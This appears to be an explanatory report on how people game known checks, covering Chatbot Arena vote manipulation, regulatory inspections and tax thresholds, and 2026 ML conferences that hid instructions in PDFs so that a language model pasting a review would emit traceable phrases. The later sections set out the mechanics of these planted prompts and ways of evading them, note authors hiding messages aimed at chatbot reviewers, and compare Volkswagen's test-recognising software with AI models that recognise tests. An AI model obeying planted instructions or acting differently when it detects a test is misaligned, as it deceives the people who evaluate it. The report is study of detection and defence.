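Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A violator here votes for or against a particular model regardless of the quality of its answers. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues worked with the platform's developers on ways to detect violators. They showed that a determined manipulator can recognise a model even when its name is withheld. In a simulation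 based on 1.67 million past votes, 696 dishonest votes were enough to move the second-ranked model into first place. The platform said at the time that it knew of no actual attempt to do this.

One of their defences is a likelihood test. The platform uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to cast each vote. For a user with votes x₁ to xₙ, it multiplies these probabilities together to get L, the likelihood of the whole sequence, and calculates

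T = −2 ln(L)

A large T means the votes would be unusual for an honest user. The platform simulates many honest users and finds the share whose T is at least as large. If this share, the p-value, is below 0.01, the test flags the user.

Suppose a user votes in ten contests, and in each one 80% of honest voters prefer the same model. An honest user will vote against the majority at least five times with probability 3.3%, and at least six times with probability 0.6%. The test would therefore flag a user who did so six times but not one who did so five times.

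The significance level of 0.01 is also the false positive rate the platform is prepared to accept. The past votes came from 477,322 users, so if all of them had been honest, the test could have flagged up to about 4,800. Because the test compares each person with the average voter, an honest chemist who values something most users don't notice is more likely to be flagged.

The test works well against manipulators who vote at random whenever their target isn't one of the two models on offer. But the public leaderboard tells them how to do better. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the ratings Q of two models i and j into the probability that a voter prefers i:

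Pr(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

where s sets the scale. If s is 174, for example, a lead of 100 points means that about 64% of voters prefer the higher-rated model. Anyone can do this calculation from the published ratings, so a manipulator can vote like an ordinary user in every contest that doesn't involve the target. Huang and colleagues found that manipulators who used the public ranking in this way easily escaped the test. Keeping the 0.01 threshold secret would not have helped much, since the ratings had already revealed what normal behaviour looks like.

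Their remedy is to add random noise to the ratings before publishing them. The platform keeps the true ratings, so it knows how honest users vote and also how someone who copies the published ratings would vote. It can then compare the two explanations for a user's votes with the ratio

Λ = Pr(votes | copying the published ratings) / Pr(votes | honest)

and flag users for whom Λ is high. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate would catch more of these copiers.

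Suppose honest users prefer model A to model B 64% of the time, but the noise makes the published ratings equal. In 100 contests between them, honest users will choose A about 64 times and copiers about 50 times. If the platform flags anyone who chooses A 52 times or fewer, it will flag about 1% of honest users and 69% of copiers. With 200 contests and a similar false positive rate, it would flag about 95% of copiers.

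The noise makes the leaderboard less accurate for everybody else. Huang and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy as the average number of places models moved, and found that more noise improved detection but disturbed the ranking more. If two models are really 5 points apart and each rating gets noise with a standard deviation of 10, the published order will be wrong about 36% of the time. Giving each user a differently perturbed version would create another weakness, because 100 users could reduce that standard deviation from 10 to 1 by averaging their copies.

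### The cost of manipulation

Huang and colleagues do not expect to stop a manipulator with enough money, who could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate. They judge defences by how much they add to the manipulator's total cost:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

- N is the number of actions the manipulation requires, counting prompts as well as votes.
- m is the largest number of actions that one account can perform.
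- ⌈N/m⌉ is N divided by m, rounded up, which gives the number of accounts needed.
- c_account is the cost of obtaining an account.
- c_action is the cost of each action.
- c_detector is the one-off cost of the manipulator's own tool for recognising the target model.

Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total cost is about c_detector, which they estimated at $440. Moving the second-ranked model into first place took about 45,000 prompts in the simulation, because most contests don't include that model. If each account cost $1 and could submit 100 prompts, the manipulator would need 450 accounts and the total would rise to $890. With a limit of ten prompts per account, it would be $4,940.

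Evaluators could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The manipulator would then have to prepare for each prompt separately, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. This defence may fail if the target's answers carry a mark that the manipulator can recognise on any prompt.

| Defence | Effect on the formula | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Login through an email, phone or social media account | Raises c_account | Less anonymity, which may change how people use the site |
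| Limit on actions per account | Lowers m | Heavy users can't contribute as much |
| CAPTCHA for each vote | Raises c_action | A little time on every vote |
| Ignoring repeated prompts | Raises c_action | Votes on common questions count for less or nothing |
| Likelihood test with perturbed ratings | Lowers m, because accounts can cast fewer votes before a flag | A less accurate ranking and some false accusations |

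Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for example by setting it at the median. That would be strict, since up to half of honest users would want to do more than it allowed. Requiring a login is probably the least burdensome of these defences, because most people already have an account they can use.

### What Arena discloses now

LMSYS, the research group behind Arena, promised in its 2024 policy to publish its method for identifying anomalous users so that others could reproduce the analysis (LMSYS, 2024). Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, no longer mentions anomalous users. Arena still publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and refers readers to earlier academic papers for the technical details.

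According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". In January 2026 it began more consistently applying its filters for data quality and for votes in which a model's identity had leaked. It gave no thresholds for these filters and did not say whether the voter filter uses the test that Huang and colleagues proposed. By contrast, when Arena changed its scoring of AI agents in autumn 2026, it explained the reasons at length and linked to full technical definitions.

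Arena has therefore gone from promising to publish its whole method to publishing how it ranks models but not how it catches manipulators. It may also enforce limits it doesn't advertise, since it tells users in its *FAQ* that they can submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Perturbing the ratings would be harder to reconcile with what Arena makes public, because Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases, and an auditor who recalculated the ratings would find that they didn't match the published ones.

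## How people behave when they know how they are checked

Some agencies publish part of how they check people, and others check so regularly that people can work it out. Researchers have used these cases to measure how much gaming follows. People might know a check's schedule, its threshold, or the feature it measures. In nearly all the cases below, they knew the feature throughout, so the evidence is much better on schedules and thresholds.

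### Air monitors on a public calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on fine particles in the air, and monitoring stations measure whether each county meets them. In the agency's 1993 figures, a station cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran one day in six, so the agency let many stations use the six-day schedule. It publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories, and its state can lose federal highway money.

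Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to track pollution around 1,193 monitoring stations that ran one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap near stations that ran every day. When a one-day-in-six station closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days.

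More than 800 other stations measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same schedule, but no legal limit applied to their readings. Zou found no gap there either, so knowing the schedule did damage only where someone had a penalty to avoid.

The gap also varied widely around this average. It was over 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and there was no gap when the level had been far below the limit. Suppose ground-level pollution changes by the same 7%, and a county has 15.5 micrograms on unmonitored days and 14.5 on monitored ones. Its true average for the month is 15.3, but the official record shows 14.5. The limit applies to a three-year average, so one such month would not determine whether the county meets it, but the gaming is concentrated in the places where a small error is most likely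 to change the result.

Zou could not identify who cut the pollution. He suspects that local governments were involved, since factories rarely see the previous month's readings. City warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy were 10% more likely to start on a monitoring day. But he estimates that the monitoring schedule affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so they probably explain little of the gap. The satellite data are also limited to one pass a day, at about 10:30 in the morning.

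Keeping the monitoring schedule secret would be difficult, because local agencies help run the monitoring and someone has to prepare the filters. Monitoring more often looks more practical. Near stations that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou found signs of gaming at the every-third-day stations that were far from any daily monitor.

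Even daily air monitoring depends on whoever runs the monitor, since someone who can switch it off when they expect bad air doesn't need to know the schedule. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Inspections with and without warning

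The air study compares monitored days with unmonitored ones, but it has no group of counties with a secret monitoring calendar. Restaurant inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, allow a more direct comparison of announced and unannounced checks. In May 2020 the county began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, to protect vulnerable people from COVID-19. It had to schedule these calls in advance, while most other establishments continued to receive surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 505 establishments that switched to video with 9,663 that did not.

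An inspector on a video call might miss a dirty floor, so Makofske looked first at five rules that inspectors check with a test both on video and in person, such as a thermometer reading or a test strip dipped in cleaning solution. The scheduled inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules, and the decrease reversed completely when surprise visits resumed. Kitchen staff had always known the rules and the tests, but knowing the date let them fix problems just before the call.

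Across all rules, inspectors found 41% fewer violations when inspections were scheduled. On the first surprise visit afterwards, they found 28% more than the average before the switch. Makofske takes this as evidence that kitchens had become less careful once they stopped fearing a surprise. If so, announcing inspections made food less safe and violations harder to find. This is plausible, but the pandemic was much harder on hospitals and nursing homes than on most restaurants, and a comparison with other establishments cannot fully correct for that.

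Staff can also anticipate unannounced inspections. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied Las Vegas, where inspectors often check several restaurants in one building during the same visit. Inspectors found more violations at a given restaurant when they checked it first than when they checked it after its neighbours. Makofske notes in the later paper that the difference came from problems staff can fix quickly.

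A randomised trial in Denmark found no evidence that hospitals did better when they knew the inspection date. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. The researchers gave every hospital a date, but sent inspectors to the unannounced group about three months early. On most of the 113 indicators, hospitals fully met the standard in 95.9% of ratings from unannounced inspections and 96.4% of ratings from announced ones. Across all the indicators, the unannounced group did an estimated 0.6 percentage points worse, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. That interval excludes the 5-point difference the researchers had expected.

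But everyone had agreed beforehand that the results would not become public or affect a hospital's accreditation. Hospitals that knew the date therefore had little reason to prepare, much like counties whose hazardous pollutants were subject to no limit. The trial is good evidence that surprise makes little difference when nothing depends on the result, but only weak evidence about inspections with real consequences. Australia has since made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals, after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

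Announced inspections may still be better for teaching people what to do. In 2002 Minneapolis began to alternate announced and unannounced restaurant inspections, and opened each announced one with a long interview about food safety. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) compared unannounced inspections before and after the announced one. The share of inspections that cited managers for knowing too little about preventing illness fell from 43% to 30%, and the share that cited a risk of cross-contamination fell from 20% to 9%. Restaurants that had no announced inspection did not improve significantly on either measure.

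Since the later inspections were unannounced, restaurants can't have made these improvements just for the inspector's visit. But inspectors had some freedom to choose which restaurants to visit first, and those that received an announced inspection had started out worse in several respects, so they might have improved anyway. Customers also complained about these restaurants more often afterwards. The interview, rather than the advance notice, may have caused most of the improvement.

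### Predictable surprises

American nursing homes receive unannounced inspections roughly once a year, at fairly regular intervals, with 74% of inspections taking place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used daily payroll records and patient data to build an index of nursing homes' effort, which combined staffing with measures such as the use of antipsychotic drugs. Effort was lowest in the middle of the cycle, when an inspection was very unlikely, and rose as the next one approached. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern.

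Patients in the homes during the low period had not been sicker on admission. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also increased their effort sooner, which suggests that they were responding to the risk of inspection.

Gandhi and colleagues then built a model to estimate the effects of other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. With the same number of inspections, it would save 10% more lives if the timing were completely unpredictable and 12.9% fewer if inspections came at fixed intervals.

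Unpredictable timing increases effort in the model because effort rises quickly with the first few percentage points of inspection risk and more slowly after that. A constant moderate risk therefore produces more effort than a long period of low risk followed by a period of high risk. This argument resembles the case for secrecy in Lazear's model of speeding drivers. Unpredictable timing has a small drawback, since some homes would go longer without an inspection and regulators would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week.

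These figures come from a simulation, and a real change in timing might work differently. If they are roughly right, a predictable schedule would do only moderate damage. Inspections at fixed intervals would keep about 87% of their present benefit, because a nursing home that neglects its patients for most of the year can't fix everything in the week before an inspection.

An inspection also stops being a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Edelman (2025), for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, describes research showing that nursing homes change their staffing and care during an inspection and revert as soon as it ends. The average inspection lasts about five days, so inspectors who judge staffing by what they see on the fourth day may overrate the home. Daily payroll records for the weeks before the visit would be much harder to improve at short notice.

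### Publicity without a date

An agency can publicise its enforcement without telling people when to expect it. In January 2012 Italian tax officials carried out one-day raids on about 150 businesses in Genoa and about 350 in Milan. Businesses in both cities had no warning, but in Milan the officials invited television stations to broadcast the raid live. Battiston, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Audit Publicity and Tax Compliance*, compared value-added tax payments in 18 consumer sectors in the two cities. Payments for that month rose by more than 7 million euros in total in Milan relative to Genoa.

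The businesses in Milan learned that raids happened, but not where or when the next one would be, so they could not avoid being caught by behaving well only on a particular day. The effect may be larger than the estimate, because businesses in Genoa could have seen the news from Milan. But the estimate comes from comparing two cities over a short period. If officials broadcast every raid, viewers might also notice how few businesses were raided.

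### Thresholds that attract more scrutiny

A published threshold creates a different problem, because people can stay on the safe side of it all year. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than 6 million euros in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, but firms on both sides of the threshold pay the same tax rates. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) uses company accounts from 1995 to 2007, covering more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between 3 and 9 million euros.

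Many firms reported revenue just below the threshold of 6 million euros. If firms ignored the threshold, the number of firms should change smoothly with size. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that firms cut their reported revenue by an average of 94,000 euros, or about 1.6%. Among firms that responded to the threshold, the estimated average cut was between 276,000 and 520,000 euros.

A firm could stay below the threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. Firms just below it reported unusually high spending on materials and unusually low wages relative to their revenue. Lower production alone would not explain that combination, but misreporting would, since exaggerating purchases reduces taxable profit and paying workers off the books avoids payroll tax. Every firm in the country knew that the tax authority looked at revenue, but knowing the threshold gave only those near 6 million a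 reason to report slightly less.

The study can't show whether a secret threshold would have worked better. Firms would probably have discovered the threshold once the special unit started contacting them and their competitors. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculate that extending the stricter monitoring to smaller firms would bring substantial benefits, and they recommend doing so.

A 1970 law requires American banks to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars to the government, and the threshold is public. People with money to hide responded by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. The threshold could hardly be kept secret, since every bank teller needs to know it. In 1986 Congress instead made splitting transactions to avoid a report a separate offence, called structuring. Banks also look for suspicious patterns of smaller deposits, so someone who deposits 9,500 dollars several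 times in a week may attract more attention than someone who deposits 12,000 once.

Making it an offence to split deposits to stay under the threshold helps the government catch people who know the threshold, but it can also catch honest people. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only 10,000 dollars in cash, for example, has an innocent reason to make smaller deposits. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a sample of 278 structuring cases brought by the Internal Revenue Service and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Congress restricted seizures in such cases in 2019. The published threshold did lead to gaming, but nobody knows how much it reduced detection, because the people who split their deposits without attracting attention can't be counted.

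### A threshold that raised reported income

Spanish firms escape scrutiny by reporting less, whereas an Italian scheme called the Sector Studies let small businesses and the self-employed escape some scrutiny by reporting more. Each year the tax agency gave them software that predicted their revenue from details such as their costs. A business that declared at least the predicted amount was safe from audits under the scheme. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, analysed more than 26 million Sector Studies files from 2007 to 2016.

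In their model, a business with true income y chooses the declared income d that maximises

y − τd − τγp(d)(y − d) − c(y − d)

Here τ is the tax rate, γ is the multiple of the evaded tax that a business pays if caught, p(d) is the chance of an audit, and c is the cost of concealing income. Suppose τ is 30%, γ is 2, and concealing e thousand euros costs e²/400 thousand euros. If the agency keeps its rule secret and businesses all expect a 10% chance of an audit, each will conceal 48,000 euros. Now suppose the agency announces a threshold of 100,000 euros, with a 20% chance of an audit below it and none at or above it.

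| True income (thousand euros) | Declared under the secret rule | Declared under the announced threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 62 | 74 | +12 |
| 120 | 72 | 100 | +28 |
| 150 | 102 | 100 | −2 |
| 170 | 122 | 110 | −12 |

Disclosure makes the first two businesses declare more and the last two declare less. Whether the agency gains overall depends on the number of businesses of each kind, and therefore on how good its predictions are. A single threshold for the whole country would be far too low for some businesses and too high for others to meet.

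In the real data, many businesses declared exactly their prediction or just above it. From 2011, a reform gradually gave businesses that met their prediction more protection from audits and promised more attention to those that did not. As the model predicts, businesses that had been below their threshold declared relatively more, and those above it relatively less. On balance, reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years.

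This is the strongest evidence here that publishing a threshold can help the evaluator, but the 16.2% comes from a larger difference in audit risk at thresholds that were already public. Di Gregorio and colleagues need their model to conclude from this result that disclosure works better than secrecy. In an earlier version of the paper, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) also used a model, but estimated the effect of disclosure more directly and found that it raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7%. Neither version had data on Italian businesses under a secret rule.

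The scheme also gave businesses a reason to try to lower their predictions by misreporting the details behind them. But the usual way to reduce taxable profit is to claim higher costs, which raised the prediction.

### Cars that recognised the test

Before 2015, regulators in the US and Europe approved new cars mainly through laboratory tests. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise these tests. According to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving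 cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers also knew the limit and which gases the regulators measured, but every manufacturer needs to know both to design a legal car. The harm came from the details of the test, which allowed the software to recognise when a car was being tested. The same problem arises with AI models that recognise tests. Like the calendar for air monitors, the published driving sequence let the company identify the rare occasions when it needed to comply.

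Within days of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add more tests but declined to say what they would be. The European Union chose to publish more about its additional test, which new models have had to pass since September 2017. The test takes place on public roads, with portable instruments on board. The rules set out the method and the permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, but traffic and weather make every drive different, so the software cannot recognize the test by a fixed sequence.

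A manufacturer can still game the test's published limits by designing a car that runs cleanly within the permitted ranges and pollutes more outside them. The EU can reduce this gaming by widening the ranges to cover more of the conditions in which people actually drive. Manufacturers then gain less from knowing the rules, just as knowing the monitoring schedule doesn't help polluters when air monitors run every day.

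## Detecting AI-written reviews and papers at machine learning conferences in 2026

Machine learning researchers are better placed than restaurants or nursing homes to understand and evade a detector. In 2026, two of their largest conferences used three detectors to look for machine-written text, and the people they checked could find out much more about some of these detectors than others.

### Hidden phrases at ICML

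The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting and had 17,886 reviewers. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. The conference had two policies on using language models in reviewing. The conservative policy banned them at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers did not put anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy under the conservative one.

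To enforce the ban, they hid instructions in the PDF of each paper, where a language model would read them but a person normally wouldn't. The instructions told the model to include two particular phrases in its review, so a reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit the phrases too. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that they drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. The number of possible pairs is

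170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

The organisers found the right pair in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They read every flagged review, deleted those that broke the policy, and removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews were machine-written. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. ICML rejected the 497 papers on whose behalf they were reviewing, which also punished the reviewers' co-authors.

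Agarwal and colleagues admit that the measure is easy to evade, particularly once people know about it, and that the technique was public for almost the whole review period. Reviewers could have searched the PDF for hidden text or noticed two odd phrases in the answer before pasting it, but hundreds did neither. Making a method public evidently does not mean that every violator will learn about it or bother to act on it.

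### Why false flags were so unlikely

A detector that judges writing style has to assume something about how people write. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, whose method ICML adapted, avoid this by having the organisers draw a phrase at random, independently of anything the reviewer does. If an honest review happens to contain k of the |W| phrases on the list, the chance that the organisers drew one of those k is

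k / |W|

whatever the reviewer's style. A person who naturally writes like a chatbot runs no special risk.

A conference checks thousands of reviews, so it also needs to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of falsely flagging even one of them. Rao and colleagues prove that this is at most

(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_R) / |W|

where nᵢ is the number of listed phrases in review i and R is the number of reviews. If the result is higher than the organisers will accept, they set aside reviews that contain many listed phrases, or phrases that turn up in many reviews, until it is low enough. They have to do this before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper.

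The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, instead divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. Rao and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,022 reviews from a conference held before ChatGPT existed, to which they added 100 machine-written reviews containing an invented citation. With 109,989 possible combinations of surname and year, a review that contains one listed citation has a 1 in 109,989 chance of a false flag. To keep the overall risk at 1%, Bonferroni would limit each review's risk to about one in a million, which is lower than 1 in 109,989, so it could never flag anything. But the honest reviews contained only about 320 listed citations, so the overall risk was about 0.3%. Rao and colleagues' test flagged all 100 machine-written reviews and no honest ones. It also produced no false flags among 28,028 reviews from 2024.

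The length of the list mattered a great deal. When the mark was an opening phrase with 1,200 variants, the test caught only 6 of the 100 at the same overall risk. When the mark was one of 1,000 rare technical terms, the test caught none, because the average honest review already contained more than four of those terms.

ICML's pairs gave it far more possibilities than any of these. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false flag under the conservative policy at 0.0001. To see how a figure like this can arise, suppose that each of the roughly 53,000 reviews contained eight phrases from the dictionary. Each would then contain 28 pairs, and the formula gives

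53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

This only accounts for reviews that contain both phrases by coincidence. A reviewer who found the hidden text and complained about it in the review could also have written both phrases, so the organisers still needed to read each flagged review.

### What the phrases did not protect against

The random draw protects honest reviewers, but a reviewer who knows the technique can still delete the hidden instruction from the file. Some violators also escape detection because models don't always follow the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

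Rao and colleagues tested some simple ways of evading their mark, using models that are now old. When a second chatbot reworded the review, at least 94% of the invented citations survived. Asking ChatGPT whether the paper contained hidden instructions revealed them in at most 19% of cases. A reviewer could also cut off the last page, where the instruction usually was. Moving the instruction to the middle of the paper would prevent this, but in one test the model then included the citation only 46% of the time.

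A review without the phrases is therefore only weak evidence that a human wrote it. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the same idea to homework, notes that a student who retypes the question never gives the chatbot the hidden instruction.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers conducted after the review process ended. The survey excluded people ICML had already caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using a language model anyway. About 63% of all reviewers, roughly 11,000 people, were under that policy. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 reviewers broke the rule without being caught, so ICML caught fewer than one violator in five.

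That is a rough estimate. Reviewers who had won awards were more likely to answer, though correcting for this changed the 22.5% only slightly. The phrases also could not reveal many of the violations. Across both policies, reviewers most often used AI to polish their own text and to understand the paper, and someone who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone will not reproduce the phrases. The detector probably did better against reviewers who copied whole reviews, but by an unknown amount.

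Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector that judges the text itself. It classed only 52.2% of reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written, while ICML flagged 1.5%. Some of the difference must come from machine-written reviews that the phrases missed. But Pangram's other categories included "mixed", and Kim and colleagues cite research in which detectors often mistook polished human reviews for machine-written ones. The policy allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, so some reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written may have complied with it.

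Among papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, ICML had randomly moved 10% to the conservative one. It accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and the two groups' average scores were almost identical. Many reviewers ignored the policies, so this comparison can't settle whether machine-written reviews are any good. But it suggests that the missed violations did less damage to ICML's decisions than to its promise to authors. Authors had submitted 29% of papers with a request for reviewers who didn't use language models.

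Some survey respondents praised the hidden phrases but thought them "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could avoid them. Ben Recht, a computer scientist, predicts in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* that next year's reviewers will check papers for watermarks before giving them to ChatGPT. If he is right, the 795 reviews caught this time are a poor guide to how many the same method would catch again. A model that learns to ignore hidden instructions would also defeat the method, even if the reviewer didn't know about it.

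Later designs try to work even when a reviewer who breaks the rules suspects a hidden mark. *SemTrace* (2026) looks for facts from the paper under review instead of fixed phrases. It was tested against an attacker who knew that a review might carry a mark but had neither the secret key nor the paper. Real reviewers always have the paper, so the method would face a harder test at a conference.

### Hidden phrases at NeurIPS

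The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used a similar measure for its December 2026 meeting. Its rule was narrower than ICML's conservative policy, because reviewers could use chatbots for background research but could not upload the papers, which are confidential. Nihar Shah, a co-author of Rao's who led the ICML effort, says he shared the method with the NeurIPS team. But the organising committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention" (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

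Some reviewers noticed the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents when he reviews, which made some of it visible. Researchers had already caught some authors hiding messages in papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots, so Auer thought he had found another case and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing reviewers discuss it on Reddit. He thinks other papers may have suffered in the same way. The committee says it has been telling reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the authors, but this doesn't reach reviewers who don't ask.

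NeurIPS could have prevented this confusion by announcing that the organisers might add hidden text, without revealing the phrases. The announcement would have warned some violators. But at ICML, hundreds of reviewers submitted reviews containing the phrases when the technique was already public, so NeurIPS might have caught only slightly fewer violators. Once the prompts were on Reddit, anyone who wanted to avoid them could read about them, while an honest reviewer who hadn't seen the discussion might still blame the author for the hidden text.

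The secrecy also makes it hard to judge the risk of false accusations. The Transmitter reports that the phrases include "The claims of the paper", which many honest reviewers might write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's version of her own. If every paper carried the same phrases, one reviewer's discovery would expose them all, and Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, because it depends on a fresh random draw. NeurIPS may have had other safeguards, such as requiring several phrases together, but an accused reviewer cannot work out the odds of a false accusation without knowing what they were.

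Auer's main complaint was that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust on which reviewing depends. Atito called hidden prompts a poor mechanism that does not address the larger problems of peer review and puts too much blame on reviewers. Shah replied that hidden prompts are feasible, and that researchers had shown overwhelming support for them at ICML because people were tired of pasted reviews. His evidence is the response he received, which probably overrepresents people who liked the policy. Auer's objection also applies to ICML's method, but openness makes it less serious, because a reviewer who knows that a conference checks for pasted reviews can hardly call the check a trap.

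NeurIPS does not seem to have published any results by early December 2026. Its claim that publishing details would have made the prompts less effective may well be true, but there is no count of flagged reviews to test it against.

NeurIPS also ran a randomised experiment in which participants reviewed some papers unaided and others with a chatbot built into the reviewing website, with or without structured guidance. Some ICML survey respondents had asked for an official tool that keeps records, so that a conference could see how reviewers use it. Such a tool would reduce the need for hidden phrases, but it couldn't stop reviewers from using another chatbot.

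### Pangram and the position papers

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new technical results. In 2026 its chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs checked submissions with the detector Pangram. When they announced their decisions in June, they published the settings they had used, and the tests behind those settings, on the NeurIPS blog (NeurIPS, 2026).

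Pangram divides a paper into windows, of 250 to 350 words by default, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags, so a paper can score 100% even if AI did not write every word.

At the default setting, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%. The chairs thought this surprisingly high and compared it with the scores of other papers. Of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, all written before ChatGPT was released, none reached 50%. In the previous year's position paper track, 8.2% of papers scored 100%, as did 2.1% in another NeurIPS track in 2026.

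The chairs also worried that a large window could make a small amount of AI text look like a lot. They tried windows of about 100 words and tested both sizes on ten "position papers" written entirely by ChatGPT.

| Window size | Submissions scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% | ChatGPT papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
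| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |

The share of papers that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7% with the smaller window, but this doesn't mean that Pangram had wrongly flagged the other 30%. Most submissions still scored above 50%. The smaller window made Pangram less likely to flag nearly all of a paper, even when the paper was machine-written, so choosing a window size involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold. If the chairs had published only one of the two figures, readers couldn't have seen how much the result depended on window size.

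They chose the smaller window and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, normally without appeal:

- 77 papers scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another rejected submission, or with several solo-authored papers of which at least one also scored this high.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% with no such additional evidence. The chairs asked their authors for a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI edits.

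These rules are lenient towards a violator with a moderate score, which the chairs intended. The evidence that they are safe for honest authors is weaker. The chairs took passages from ten of the 2022 papers and had a language model edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits and all the clearly forbidden ones. But a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of permitted edits would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in ten. The 159 older papers are a larger sample, but their authors can't have used ChatGPT for the copy-editing that the 2026 policy allowed.

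Pangram estimates from its own audits that its false positive rate is about 1 in 10,000. Even if that is right on average, Requarth, in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, worries that the errors may fall repeatedly on people who write like AI, and knows of no plan by Pangram to estimate its error rates in actual use. ICML protects such people by drawing new phrases for each paper, whereas Pangram may wrongly flag the same author at every conference.

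### Which authors a flag identifies

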